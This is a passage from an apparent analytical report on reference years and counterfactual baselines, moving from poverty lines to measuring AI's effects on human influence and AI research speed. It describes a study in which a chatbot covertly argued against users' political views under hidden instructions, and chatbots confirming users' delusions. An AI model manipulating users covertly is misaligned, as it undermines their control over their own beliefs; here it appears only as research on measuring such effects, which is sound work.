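In return, Britain has more accurate income data and a poverty line that reflects how people live now. IFS is cautious even about the accuracy, because the survey still includes too few people on benefits. Clegg puts the undercount at 1.1 million families on universal credit in 2022/23, and thinks correcting it could push poverty rates back up.

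DWP could have kept the old line as a second series. To explain the revision, it calculated three years of rates using the new data and the old line, so the work is possible. Scotland has to do something similar, because its law requires fewer than 5% of children to be below the 2010/11 line by 2030/31. Scottish officials have told CPAG that they will keep calculating this figure. If they use the new data, the target will look closer than it did, only because the survey now captures more of families' income.

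### The World Bank's three dollars

The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is absolute, but the bank still revises it. In June 2025 it raised the line from $2.15 a day in 2017 prices to $3.00 a day in 2021 prices. Both figures are in international dollars, which adjust for differences in the cost of living between countries.

The World Bank sets the international poverty line by converting the national poverty lines of low-income countries into international dollars and taking the median. According to its *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), the median of 23 lines was Burkina Faso's, at $3.04, which the bank rounded to the nearest ten cents, giving $3.00.

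Inflation alone would have raised the old line only to $2.38, according to Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025). New data on how prices differ between countries would have brought it to $2.46. Most of the remaining 54 cents of the rise to $3 came from increases in the national lines. These increased mostly because governments had adopted better household surveys, not because they had become more generous. The new surveys recorded more non-food spending, which governments use to set their allowance for non-food needs.

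The estimated number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million. World Bank (2025) gives the regional figures.

| Region, 2022 | Old rate | New rate | Old number (millions) | New number (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 9.0% | 10.5% | 713 | 838 |
| South Asia | 9.7% | 7.3% | 186 | 142 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 37.0% | 45.5% | 448 | 559 |

South Asia's poverty rate fell because of India. A new Indian survey asks about perishable food over the past week instead of the past month. People remember the past week more easily, so the survey records more consumption, and this outweighed the higher poverty line. Africa had no revision of that size. The new price data raised measured incomes in low-income countries by an average of 21%, but the line rose by 40%. The African figures are also less certain, partly because Nigeria has no recent survey.

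The new data showed that the world's poorest were better off than the World Bank had thought. If the bank had raised the poverty line only to keep up with inflation, its estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty in 2024 would have fallen from 692 million to about 540 million. Instead, the estimate rose to 817 million because the bank raised the line further, to $3 a day.

The new line makes sense for countries that have improved their surveys, since their measured incomes and their poverty lines rose together. But a country with an old survey will look poorer than it is, because the line partly reflects better surveys elsewhere.

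The World Bank handled the break better than Britain did. It recalculated poverty back to 1990 with the new line and kept the old series available, so users can compare years using the same line. However, it kept its 2030 goal of having under 3% of the world's population below the line, although the higher line makes that goal harder to meet.

### What poverty is relative to

National poverty lines range from $1.48 a day in the Democratic Republic of Congo to $43.16 in Norway, according to Our World in Data. Someone living on $40 a day in Oslo is poor by Norwegian standards, even though that is about 27 times the Congolese poverty line.

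The British sociologist Peter Townsend argued that poverty should be measured by a society's own standards. In *Poverty in the United Kingdom* (1979), he defined people as poor if they lacked the resources for the diet, living conditions and activities customary in their society. He surveyed about 2,000 households on whether they had such things as a refrigerator, a week's holiday away from home and a cooked breakfast most days. Critics replied that many well-off people choose not to eat a cooked breakfast.

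The economist Amartya Sen raised a deeper objection in *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983). If a whole country went hungry together, relative poverty need not rise. Sen proposed that people's needs are absolute when measured in capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, but relative when measured in goods. He borrowed an example from Adam Smith: an 18th-century labourer needed a linen shirt to appear in public without shame, though the ancient Greeks and Romans had managed without linen. Similarly, where most families own cars, public transport may be so poor that a family without a car struggles to get around. That family needs the same capability as a family in a poorer country, but has to spend more to get it.

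Townsend answered that society shapes even the need for food, since the amount people must eat depends on the work they do. He also feared that talk of absolute needs would give governments an excuse for meagre benefits. That danger is real, because a line that rises only with prices gradually falls behind how most people live. But Greece's experience supports Sen's main point that a purely relative measure can miss a collapse in living standards.

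Hybrid lines are a compromise. They rise with average income, but less than in proportion. The economist James Foster proposed one in 1998 that combines an absolute line *A* with a relative line *R*:

*z* = *A*^(1−ρ) × *R*^ρ

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1, and the line rises by about ρ% when the median rises by 1%. With ρ = 0.5, a 40% fall in the median lowers the line by 23%, since 0.6^0.5 is about 0.77. A family just above the line whose income also falls by 40% is therefore counted as poor, as it should be. Choosing ρ is difficult because the right value depends on how far people think needs are social, and income surveys can't determine that.

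The World Bank also publishes a hybrid, its societal poverty line. The original version was $1 a day plus half the country's median, in 2011 prices, and never less than the extreme poverty line. When the median doubles from $4 to $8, the line rises from $3 to $5, or by 67%. The fixed dollar hardly matters in richer countries. At a median of $25, a 40% fall in the median lowers the line by 37%, so the line would have hidden a slump like Greece's almost as much as a relative line did.

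### Thresholds for human influence

An indicator of human influence needs a threshold to count the people who have too little say. Suppose researchers measure how much of an official's time people can get when they dispute a decision. The median is ten hours, and the researchers count anyone below 60% of the median, or six hours, as having little influence. An agency then hands most of its work to AI, and everyone gets a tenth of the time they got before. The median falls to one hour and the relative line falls to 36 minutes, so the same share of people are below it as before, but nearly everyone is below a line fixed at six hours.

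The relative measure would still show who had lost the most, as it did in Greece. But it would be a poor main measure of gradual disempowerment, because the fear is that people will all lose influence at the same time.

The fixed line would become less useful over time. By 2045, six hours with an official might be more than anybody needs, if software makes few mistakes and corrects them within a minute. The line would also leave out new needs, such as finding out what data an automated system used.

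Sen's distinction allows a threshold that fixes the capability and lets the means change. The threshold could be that a person can get a wrong decision corrected within 30 days. This might take a phone call and a letter in 2026, but access to the system's records and software to interpret them in 2045. Researchers could test it each year by following a sample of people affected by decisions that independent reviewers had found to be wrong. They should also record how long people wait when the 30-day limit is missed, because a 20% failure rate is less serious if those people wait 40 days than if they never get an answer.

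A fully automated office could pass this test even if nobody could change its rules. So the indicator would need a second threshold, such as whether citizens can get a harmful rule changed within a year. Someone has to choose these capabilities, and an agency choosing its own would probably pick those it already provides.

Moving a fixed line to a newer year is also more dangerous for tracking human influence than for tracking poverty. British incomes had grown since 2010/11, so the newer line was higher and made absolute poverty look worse. If human influence has been falling, a newer line will be lower and will hide whatever people lost before that year.

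## Choosing a reference year before AI

The obvious fixed baseline for an indicator of human influence is the last year before AI, if there was one. People usually suggest one of two dates. The first is 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals at recognising photographs by a wide margin, and deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, began to spread. The second is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. A third option is to give each domain, such as lending or news, its own date.

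### Three domains that automated early

Credit scoring is much older than either date. The American company Fair, Isaac (now FICO) sold its first system for scoring loan applicants in 1958 and introduced a general-purpose score in 1989. By 2012, lenders had been basing routine credit card decisions on formulas for decades.

The New York Stock Exchange began routing orders by computer in 1976. By 2010, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second accounted for more than half of US share trading. On 6 May that year, share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, too quickly for most investors to react.

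Different sites began using software to rank posts in different years. Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, and software was soon deciding which posts people saw first. Twitter mostly showed posts in chronological order until 2016.

| Domain | In 2012 | In early 2022 | A reference period that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit | Scores drove most routine decisions | Same | Before 1989 |
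| Share trading | Programs made about half of US trades | Same or more | Before about 2000 |
| Facebook's feed | Software ranked posts | Same | Before 2006 |
| Twitter's feed | Posts appeared in order of time | Software ranked posts | 2012 |
| Letters and essays | People wrote nearly all | Same | Early 2022 |

So 2022 works as a reference year for writing, and probably for personal advice, but it is far too late for the other domains. The year 2012 suits Twitter but little else in the table.

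Both dates mark advances in technology, but the indicator measures who decides. A borrower turned down by a 1990s scorecard had no more say than one turned down by a neural network today. If the aim is to measure lost human influence, the reference should be a period when people still made most of the decisions in that domain, whatever kind of software later replaced them. With a date based on deep learning, the indicator would measure only what changed after that technology arrived.

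### Objections to any date

A conventional reference year could work for automation even though automation had no clear start, which is the most basic objection to choosing one. Industrial warming had no clear start either, and 1850–1900 works as its conventional baseline. Suppose people decided 70% of an agency's cases in 2019 and decide 40% now, and old files suggest they decided about 95% in 1985. The agency can report a drop of 30 points since 2019 and estimate a drop of about 25 points between 1985 and 2019.

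The pandemic is a more practical problem because it distorted the years just before ChatGPT. In August 2020, after England cancelled school exams, its exam regulator used a formula that lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had proposed. The government abandoned the results within days. Anyone who used 2020 as the reference year for schools would conclude that people have since gained influence over grades.

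A window of several years, ending before the pandemic, avoids this. Suppose officials reheard an average of 80% of disputed benefit decisions in 2015–2019, reheard 50% in 2021, and rehear 60% now. The share has risen ten points since 2021 but is still 20 points below the earlier average. Averaging also smooths out ordinary variation, but it doesn't remove a trend. If the share was already falling steadily, the 2015–2019 average reflects the level around 2017, and the agency should say so.

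Another objection is that many people had little influence to lose. Until 1974, an American bank could legally refuse a married woman credit unless her husband signed for it. She had almost no influence over a decision that was largely the loan officer's. With 1970 as the baseline, the spread of credit scoring counts as a loss of human influence, even if it made lending fairer to her. This is a good reason not to treat the past as a goal, but change can still be measured from it. To show such differences, an indicator should measure officials' influence separately from that of the people they decide about, and break down the latter by group.

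Finally, nobody measured much of this at the time, so the choice of years should depend partly on which records survive. A well-documented window that starts slightly late may be better than an ideal one that nobody can reconstruct. If a domain has no usable records, its baseline has to be the first good measurement.

No single year therefore counts as "before AI" for all of society. For an indicator that covers many domains, 2015–2019 is probably the best common window, because it precedes both the pandemic and ChatGPT. Credit, trading and news feeds need earlier dates as well.

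### What current measures compare with

Several measures of how people use AI now exist, but most begin after people had adopted it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", which a conversation has if it could give the user false beliefs or if the user hands over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the chatbot. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

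Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential distortion of the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. An example is a chatbot confirming someone's delusion that the government is plotting against them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

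The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message the chatbot had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never go back and say so.

The trend comes from a separate set of conversations, those on which users chose to give feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common in these, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues are unsure why, and note that the kind of people who give feedback may have changed. A change in what people talk about could also raise the rate. Suppose 0.5% of software conversations and 4% of all others have this potential. If software falls from 40% to 30% of conversations, the overall rate rises from 2.6% to 2.95%, although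 no subject has become riskier. An indicator should hold the mix of subjects constant, as a price index does with its basket of goods.

A bigger limitation is that the series starts two years after ChatGPT came out. It can show whether conversations with Claude are getting worse, but not whether people have less control over their beliefs and decisions than they had before chatbots. People also took bad advice from friends, horoscopes and websites in 2015, but nobody rated 1.5 million examples of it for comparison. The 0.076% is therefore best used as a baseline for later years. User satisfaction would be a poor substitute, because users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation.

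Anthropic's Economic Index, a recurring analysis of the work people do with Claude, also starts late. It distinguishes automation, in which a person hands Claude a task, from augmentation, in which the person works on the task with Claude by learning, checking or revising.

| Report | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 57% | 43% |
| September 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| January 2026 | 52% | 45% |

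Someone who started with the September report would conclude that people were taking work back from AI, while starting with the first report would lead to the opposite conclusion. We can't learn much about human influence overall from either comparison, because the shares cover only conversations with Claude. A task that someone used to do alone and now does with Claude's help counts as augmentation, although AI's role in it has grown. The figures above also leave out businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software, and these businesses automate far more. If more work moved to that software, the chatbot's users would appear to be automating less.

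Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). That figure is hard to interpret without an earlier one, and the earlier share was not necessarily near 100%. Google engineers wrote in 2016 that automated systems made about 24,000 changes a day to the company's main code repository, while people made about 16,000. The automated changes were mostly simple, repetitive edits, and DeepMind may count changes differently. Depending on what counts as a change, 88% could be a fall from nearly 100% or a rise from a much lower share.

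Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It gives a snapshot of each, with no earlier reference point for comparison. These snapshots can become reference points if the company repeats the measurements using the same definitions.

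### Twice as fast as when?

In one recent case, the reference period largely determined the finding. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The main conclusion of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

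The public part of the evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. METR compared how quickly the index rose before and after October 2025.

| Method | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

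Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

The reference period changed as people repeated the result. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as "a year ago", but the faster pace had already begun by then, November 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares the year from October 2025 with "the previous twelve months", although METR's reference period was about 19 months long. This difference doesn't matter if progress was steady throughout the 19 months, but readers can't assume that it was. Changing the reference period would matter more if people kept comparing each year with the one before. If Anthropic held its present pace until October 2027, progress would be no faster than in the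 previous year, but still 1.9 times as fast as in METR's reference period.

METR says its estimate could be too high if the reference period was unusually slow, and there is some reason to suspect it was. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress across the industry sped up in 2024, around the time companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer argues that this speedup was mainly at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed a similar jump only in late 2025, so its reference period may have been slow because the company had not yet benefited from the same technique.

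This plausibly explains how the acceleration started, and METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025. But METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR had evidence that outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Working out AI's share requires an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI's help. The doubling alone doesn't provide that estimate, because it only compares progress with one 19-month period.

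Other work on AI progress uses other periods. Kwa (2026) discusses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked forecasters whether AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, measured by effective compute, which combines computing power with better methods. An advantage of this comparison is that METR fixed the period before anyone knew the result.

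### How Anthropic defines normal progress

Anthropic's safety policy uses a reference point in its threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects a year of progress equal to two years "at baseline". The policy compares the current pace with both a counterfactual baseline, which is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and a fixed baseline, which is the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even more acceleration.

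Using the fastest past progress rather than the average is a sensible protection against a slow reference period. If Anthropic's best stretch without AI's help was 20% faster than its average pace between March 2024 and October 2025, METR's 1.9 becomes about 1.6. But researchers already had AI coding tools during those months. If the tools had made progress 10% faster, then 1.9 times that pace is about 2.1 times the pace without them. The 20% and 10% are invented, but either adjustment would be large enough to matter. Anthropic therefore has to decide when AI's help first became significant, which is the question this section began with.

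In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version that the company's figures implied 1.97, a gap from 2 that is tiny compared with the uncertainty about normal progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against this. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

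The threshold had also changed recently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the update among the policy changes since the previous report, and Anthropic put three versions of the policy into effect between April and July 2026. As with a rebased index, the company should report results under both the old and new thresholds for a while. It would help even more if Anthropic published the dates of the period it treats as normal and the rate of progress it assigns to that period, so that others could recalculate the factor using different dates.

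## Comparing the present with an estimated world without AI

A historical baseline counts every change since a certain date, whatever caused it. If officials re-examine fewer disputes than in 2019, budget cuts or a new law may explain part of the fall. A counterfactual baseline counts only the part that AI caused. Simple arithmetic connects the two:

*observed change* = *change without AI* + *effect of AI*

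Researchers can measure only the observed change, so they have to estimate one of the other two terms and get the last by subtraction. In each of these invented examples, people decided 70% of an agency's cases in 2019.

| Share now | Estimated share now without AI | Observed change | Change without AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | −30 points | −10 | −20 |
| 40% | 40% | −30 points | −30 | 0 |
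| 70% | 85% | 0 | +15 | −15 |

The first two rows show the same loss against a 2019 baseline, although AI caused most of it in the first row and none of it in the second. The last row shows no change since 2019 because AI cancelled out a gain that people would otherwise have made. A counterfactual baseline would show zero for the second row, even though people have lost 30 points of influence. Deciding whether to withdraw the software therefore requires the effect of AI, but the observed change is needed to tell whether people are losing influence.

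"Without AI" also needs a definition. It could mean no decision software of any kind, no generative AI, or last year's AI instead of this year's. Studies that look alike often use different definitions.

### Designs and their assumptions

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who gets AI. The groups are then alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so the control group's result estimates what would have happened without AI. This works if the control group doesn't use AI, if the people with AI don't affect those without it, and if people don't drop out of one group more than the other.

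When researchers can't choose which offices or regions get AI, they can compare ones that adopt it at different times. If the share of disputes that are re-examined falls from 80% to 55% in offices that adopted AI, and from 78% to 70% in offices that haven't yet, the estimated effect is −25 − (−8) = −17 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without AI, both sets of offices would have changed by the same amount.

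Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, applied this design to 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, engineers added 30% more lines of code. The number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Code reviews took longer and reviewers asked for more revisions, so much of the extra code was held up at that stage. The study assumes that adoption dates had little to do with how fast a firm would have grown anyway. Chen and Stratton argue that the dates depended on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots took. That is plausible, though firms trying to grow quickly may also have completed these steps sooner.

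The third design, synthetic control, suits cases where only one region has adopted AI. Researchers look for a weighted mix of other regions that matches its past. Suppose officials re-examined 70% of disputes in that region before it adopted AI, and 80% and 55% in two others. Weighting those two regions 60% and 40% also gives 70%. If their rates later change to 78% and 50%, the mix predicts that the first region would have re-examined 66.8% without AI. If it actually re-examined 50%, the estimated effect is about −17 percentage points. The mix should match the region over many earlier years, since almost any two regions can be weighted to match it in a single year. Even then, the method assumes that nothing else happened to that region alone.

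### Developers' beliefs and METR's measurements

The easiest way to estimate a counterfactual is to ask people how they would have got on without AI. METR compared such answers with a randomised trial in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 experienced developers list 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The researchers defined the effect as

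*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are long out of date, so the measured slowdown doesn't describe current tools. The gap between belief and measurement is still a concern, because the developers had just worked both with and without AI and got the direction of its effect wrong.

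METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported these results:

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks the later figures probably understate how much AI helped. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put people off. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

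This kind of selection can hide most of an effect. If AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's work and 80% on the other half, the true saving is 45%. If the developer submits only tasks from the first half, the measured saving is 10%.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much AI was helping them. The median answer was that AI had tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question's wording. Speed may have risen more than value because people are using AI for many things that were not worth doing before. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap, gave the lowest estimates of value. This might mean that the others were exaggerating, or that METR's staff had overcorrected.

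The newest design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people worked on the same programming task with either a newer model, Claude Fable 5, or an older one, Opus 4.6. Those with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The reference point, however, is an older AI. If people worked 1.8 times as fast with each new model as with the one before, the trial would give the same result each time, however far people had moved from working alone. Researchers could multiply the results together, as statisticians do with a chained index, but they would still need a good estimate of the first link, from no AI to some AI.

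### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

An effect on opinion matters more for human influence than an effect on speed. Chatbots can be very persuasive in experiments that pay people to discuss politics with them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether this persuasiveness carries over to ordinary use. They built a chatbot, recruited registered voters from three American states and gave them four weeks to get used to it. Then they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

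One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary version for the same eight weeks, and at the end one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

| Treatment | Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 95% confidence interval |
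|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 1 point | −1.6 to 3.7 points |
| One open conversation | 21 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

A more sensitive scale that combined three questions also showed a roughly tenfold difference, with an effect of 0.034 standard deviations in the first group and 0.36 in the other. One reason was that 40% of the first group never saw the hidden argument, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings for it. The hidden arguments were also short. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

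Timing probably explains some of the difference. Velez and colleagues measured opinions straight after the open conversation, while many of the covert remarks were weeks old. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, an effect of 0.168 standard deviations shrank to 0.101 in three weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times the covert effect.

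Researchers can't estimate an effect on society from a laboratory result until someone has measured how often people are exposed. If one adult in a hundred has an openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot in a given year, a 21-point effect moves national opinion by about 0.2 points. The experiment covered only one issue and used a deliberately restrained chatbot, so a company determined to persuade people might have a larger effect. But Velez and colleagues found that even with this restraint, people in the covert group were less willing to keep using the chatbot.

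The control group also used a chatbot, so the trial measured the added effect of the hidden instructions, not the effect of chatbots in general on opinion. If the ordinary version had shifted views by five points in every group, the difference between the groups would still have been about one point.

### How forest projects inflated their baselines

Without a control group, someone has to predict what would have happened, and that person may have a stake in the answer. Forest carbon credits show the risk. Under REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation), a project protects a forest and sells credits for the clearing it prevents. The number of credits depends on the baseline, a forecast of how much forest would have disappeared without the project. A project that forecasts a loss of 1,000 hectares a year and loses 200 can sell credits for 800 hectares. If only 275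 hectares would have been lost without the project, it has saved 75.

Project developers had a lot of freedom in these forecasts. They chose a reference area to represent the forest without protection, and most used one of four approved methods, according to West, Bomfim and Haya in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*. Thales West told Mongabay (2020) that baselines often assumed the previous ten years' deforestation would continue for the next ten. In the Brazilian Amazon, annual deforestation fell by over 80% between 2004 and 2012, partly because the government enforced its laws better. A project with a baseline from before the fall could take credit for reductions caused by that enforcement.

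In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, Swinfield, Williams and colleagues combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects. The evaluations compared the deforestation observed in each project with that in similar unprotected forest. Together, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). A few very large projects pushed up that figure, and the average project's ratio was 4.1. Still, 36 of the 44 seemed to reduce deforestation, though the reduction was statistically significant for only 12.

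The reference area for one project in Peru was a poor match, even though it was right next to the project. It was on average 14 hours' travel from the nearest healthcare, compared with 26 for the project, and only 78% of it was forested, compared with 95% of the project. Loggers and farmers could reach it much more easily. For 17 projects, Swinfield and colleagues had enough data to start from the independent estimate and put the projects' own choices back in one at a time.

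| Calculation | Median avoided deforestation, % of forest a year |
|---|---|
| Independent estimate | 0.18 |
| Using the project's own figure for losses inside it | 0.20 |
| Also using the project's reference area | 0.64 |
| Also allowing for its maps missing some losses in that area | 0.35 |
| The project's certified claim | 0.95 |

The last jump in the table is attributed to the forecasting models, but it is whatever the other steps leave unexplained, so it is the least certain part of the table.

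Defenders of the projects reply that the independent studies disagree with one another and rely on global satellite maps that miss deforestation which local maps would catch. The complaint about maps is weak, because inside 36 projects the global map found a median loss of 0.26% a year, while the projects' own maps found only 0.17%. Nobody could repeat this check for the reference areas, because the projects had rarely published losses there. The disagreement between studies is a fairer point, since small changes in method can alter the result for a single project. Several of Swinfield's co-authors also worked on the evaluations they were combining. But for the original claims to be right, the evaluators would have to be wrong by a factor of ten in total, and ordinary disagreements over method seem unlikely to produce an error that large.

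Lawsuits and new disclosure rules followed, according to West (2025). Under newer crediting methods, independent analysts set the baseline instead of developers, using a region's average deforestation over the previous five or six years. This removes the worst conflict of interest, but the baseline is still a forecast, and in unprotected regions such forecasts have differed from actual deforestation by as much as 100%. Swinfield and colleagues would rather issue credits only after measuring both the project and its comparison areas.

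An agency that wants to defend its AI system has the same incentive as a forest project to make its forecast bleak, because a bleaker forecast makes the system's damage look smaller. Suppose officials re-examined 80% of disputes before the system arrived and re-examine 50% now. If independent researchers estimate that the share would have been 75% without AI, the estimated reduction due to the system is 25 percentage points. If the agency claims that rising caseloads would have lowered the share to 55% anyway, the estimated reduction is only five points. The agency may be right, but neither it nor its supplier should make the forecast. The forecasters should also publish their method before they know the result.

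### When everyone uses AI

Even honest researchers will find the estimate harder to make each year, because fewer people will be able to show what life without AI is like. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that gave two months' access to Claude Code, a coding agent, to 400 social scientists who had not adopted such tools before. But the control group was free to use AI, and many did. For cleaning data, 25% of the control group used AI, compared with 34% of the treated group. Among the social scientists surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026.

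The treated group started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers. These results measure the effect of offering people an agent where AI is already widespread. If AI affects an outcome only for those who use it, and use differs by nine percentage points between the groups, their average outcomes will differ by only 9% of that effect. Researchers can estimate the full effect by dividing the difference by 0.09, but the margin of error grows by the same factor, from four points to about 44.

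Staggered adoption stops working for a similar reason. Once every office has AI, late adopters can be compared only with early adopters. If AI reduces officials' influence by five points a year, starting when an office adopts it, an office that adopts it in 2030 loses five points that year, and so does an office that adopted it in 2026. Comparing their losses that year would give an estimated effect of zero.

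AI also affects offices that never adopt it. Claimants may send them thousands of appeals written by chatbots, leaving officials less time for each. Suppose AI causes the share of disputes that are re-examined to fall from 80% to 50% in offices that use it and from 80% to 70% in offices that don't. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 20 points, although the full effect in offices with AI is 30. Spillovers can also make an estimate too large. A forest project that drives loggers into the comparison area makes its own protection look more effective than it is.

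The main difficulty is that institutions would have developed differently without AI. An agency might have hired more staff, simplified its rules or automated the work with older software, and nobody can observe which it would have done. If the estimated trend without AI could be wrong by one point a year, the estimated level could be wrong by five points after five years and 20 points after 20. A fixed baseline doesn't have this problem, since a well-measured value for 2019 will be as accurate in 2040 as it was in 2019. Gradual disempowerment makes the estimate harder still, because part of the feared effect works through whole societies. A government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes may neglect all of them, including those whose local office never bought AI software.

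Researchers already work without a control group. When Epoch AI analyzed one software project, it had no comparison group of engineers working without AI, so it used AI models to estimate how long the work would have taken engineers without AI. METR likewise had no AI-free version of Anthropic for comparison when it estimated AI's share of the company's recent acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR could rule out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. Ruling out rival explanations is sensible, but it can't exclude causes that nobody thought of.

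### Keeping comparison groups without AI

One way to make this comparison is to keep some people or offices without AI on purpose. They lose the benefits of AI, and that loss grows as AI improves. METR warns that trials may become more expensive for this reason, and the median worker in its survey said they would give up 29% of salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats that figure as weak evidence because nobody actually lost money or tools.

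In public services, keeping a comparison group without AI would also place a burden on claimants. If AI cuts the wait for a benefit decision from 30 days to five, families in the comparison group wait 25 days longer for money they may need for rent. If the AI makes more mistakes, those families are better off. An agency should therefore choose the group by lottery, tell people about it, let urgent cases leave the group and decide in advance what result would end the trial.

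The group of cases decided without AI can be small. Each year an agency could send 1,000 randomly chosen cases to officials who work without AI, and compare the outcomes with those of 1,000 ordinary cases. At two hours a case, this would take 2,000 hours, a little more than one official's working year. The measured difference between the groups would be accurate to within about four percentage points. Some officials would also stay in practice at deciding cases themselves, which would be useful if the software failed.

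The comparison that such a group provides changes over time. By 2040 its officials may have learned the job from software, under rules written for software, and may be reading appeals that chatbots drafted. Their decisions would show what happens when an agency takes AI away from a case at that point, not what the agency would have become without AI. Whole offices that adopt AI years later than others give a closer estimate of the agency without AI, because their staffing and habits have not yet adjusted to it, but the agency has to hold the lottery before the software is in use everywhere.

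## Setting a target level of human control

A comparison group can show how many decisions officials would review if they had no AI, but not how many they ought to review. Suppose they would review 80% without AI and review 55% with it. The 25-point gap might be a serious loss, or it might consist of routine renewals that nobody needed to read. To tell which, someone has to set a normative target and defend it.

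### Why the past is a poor standard

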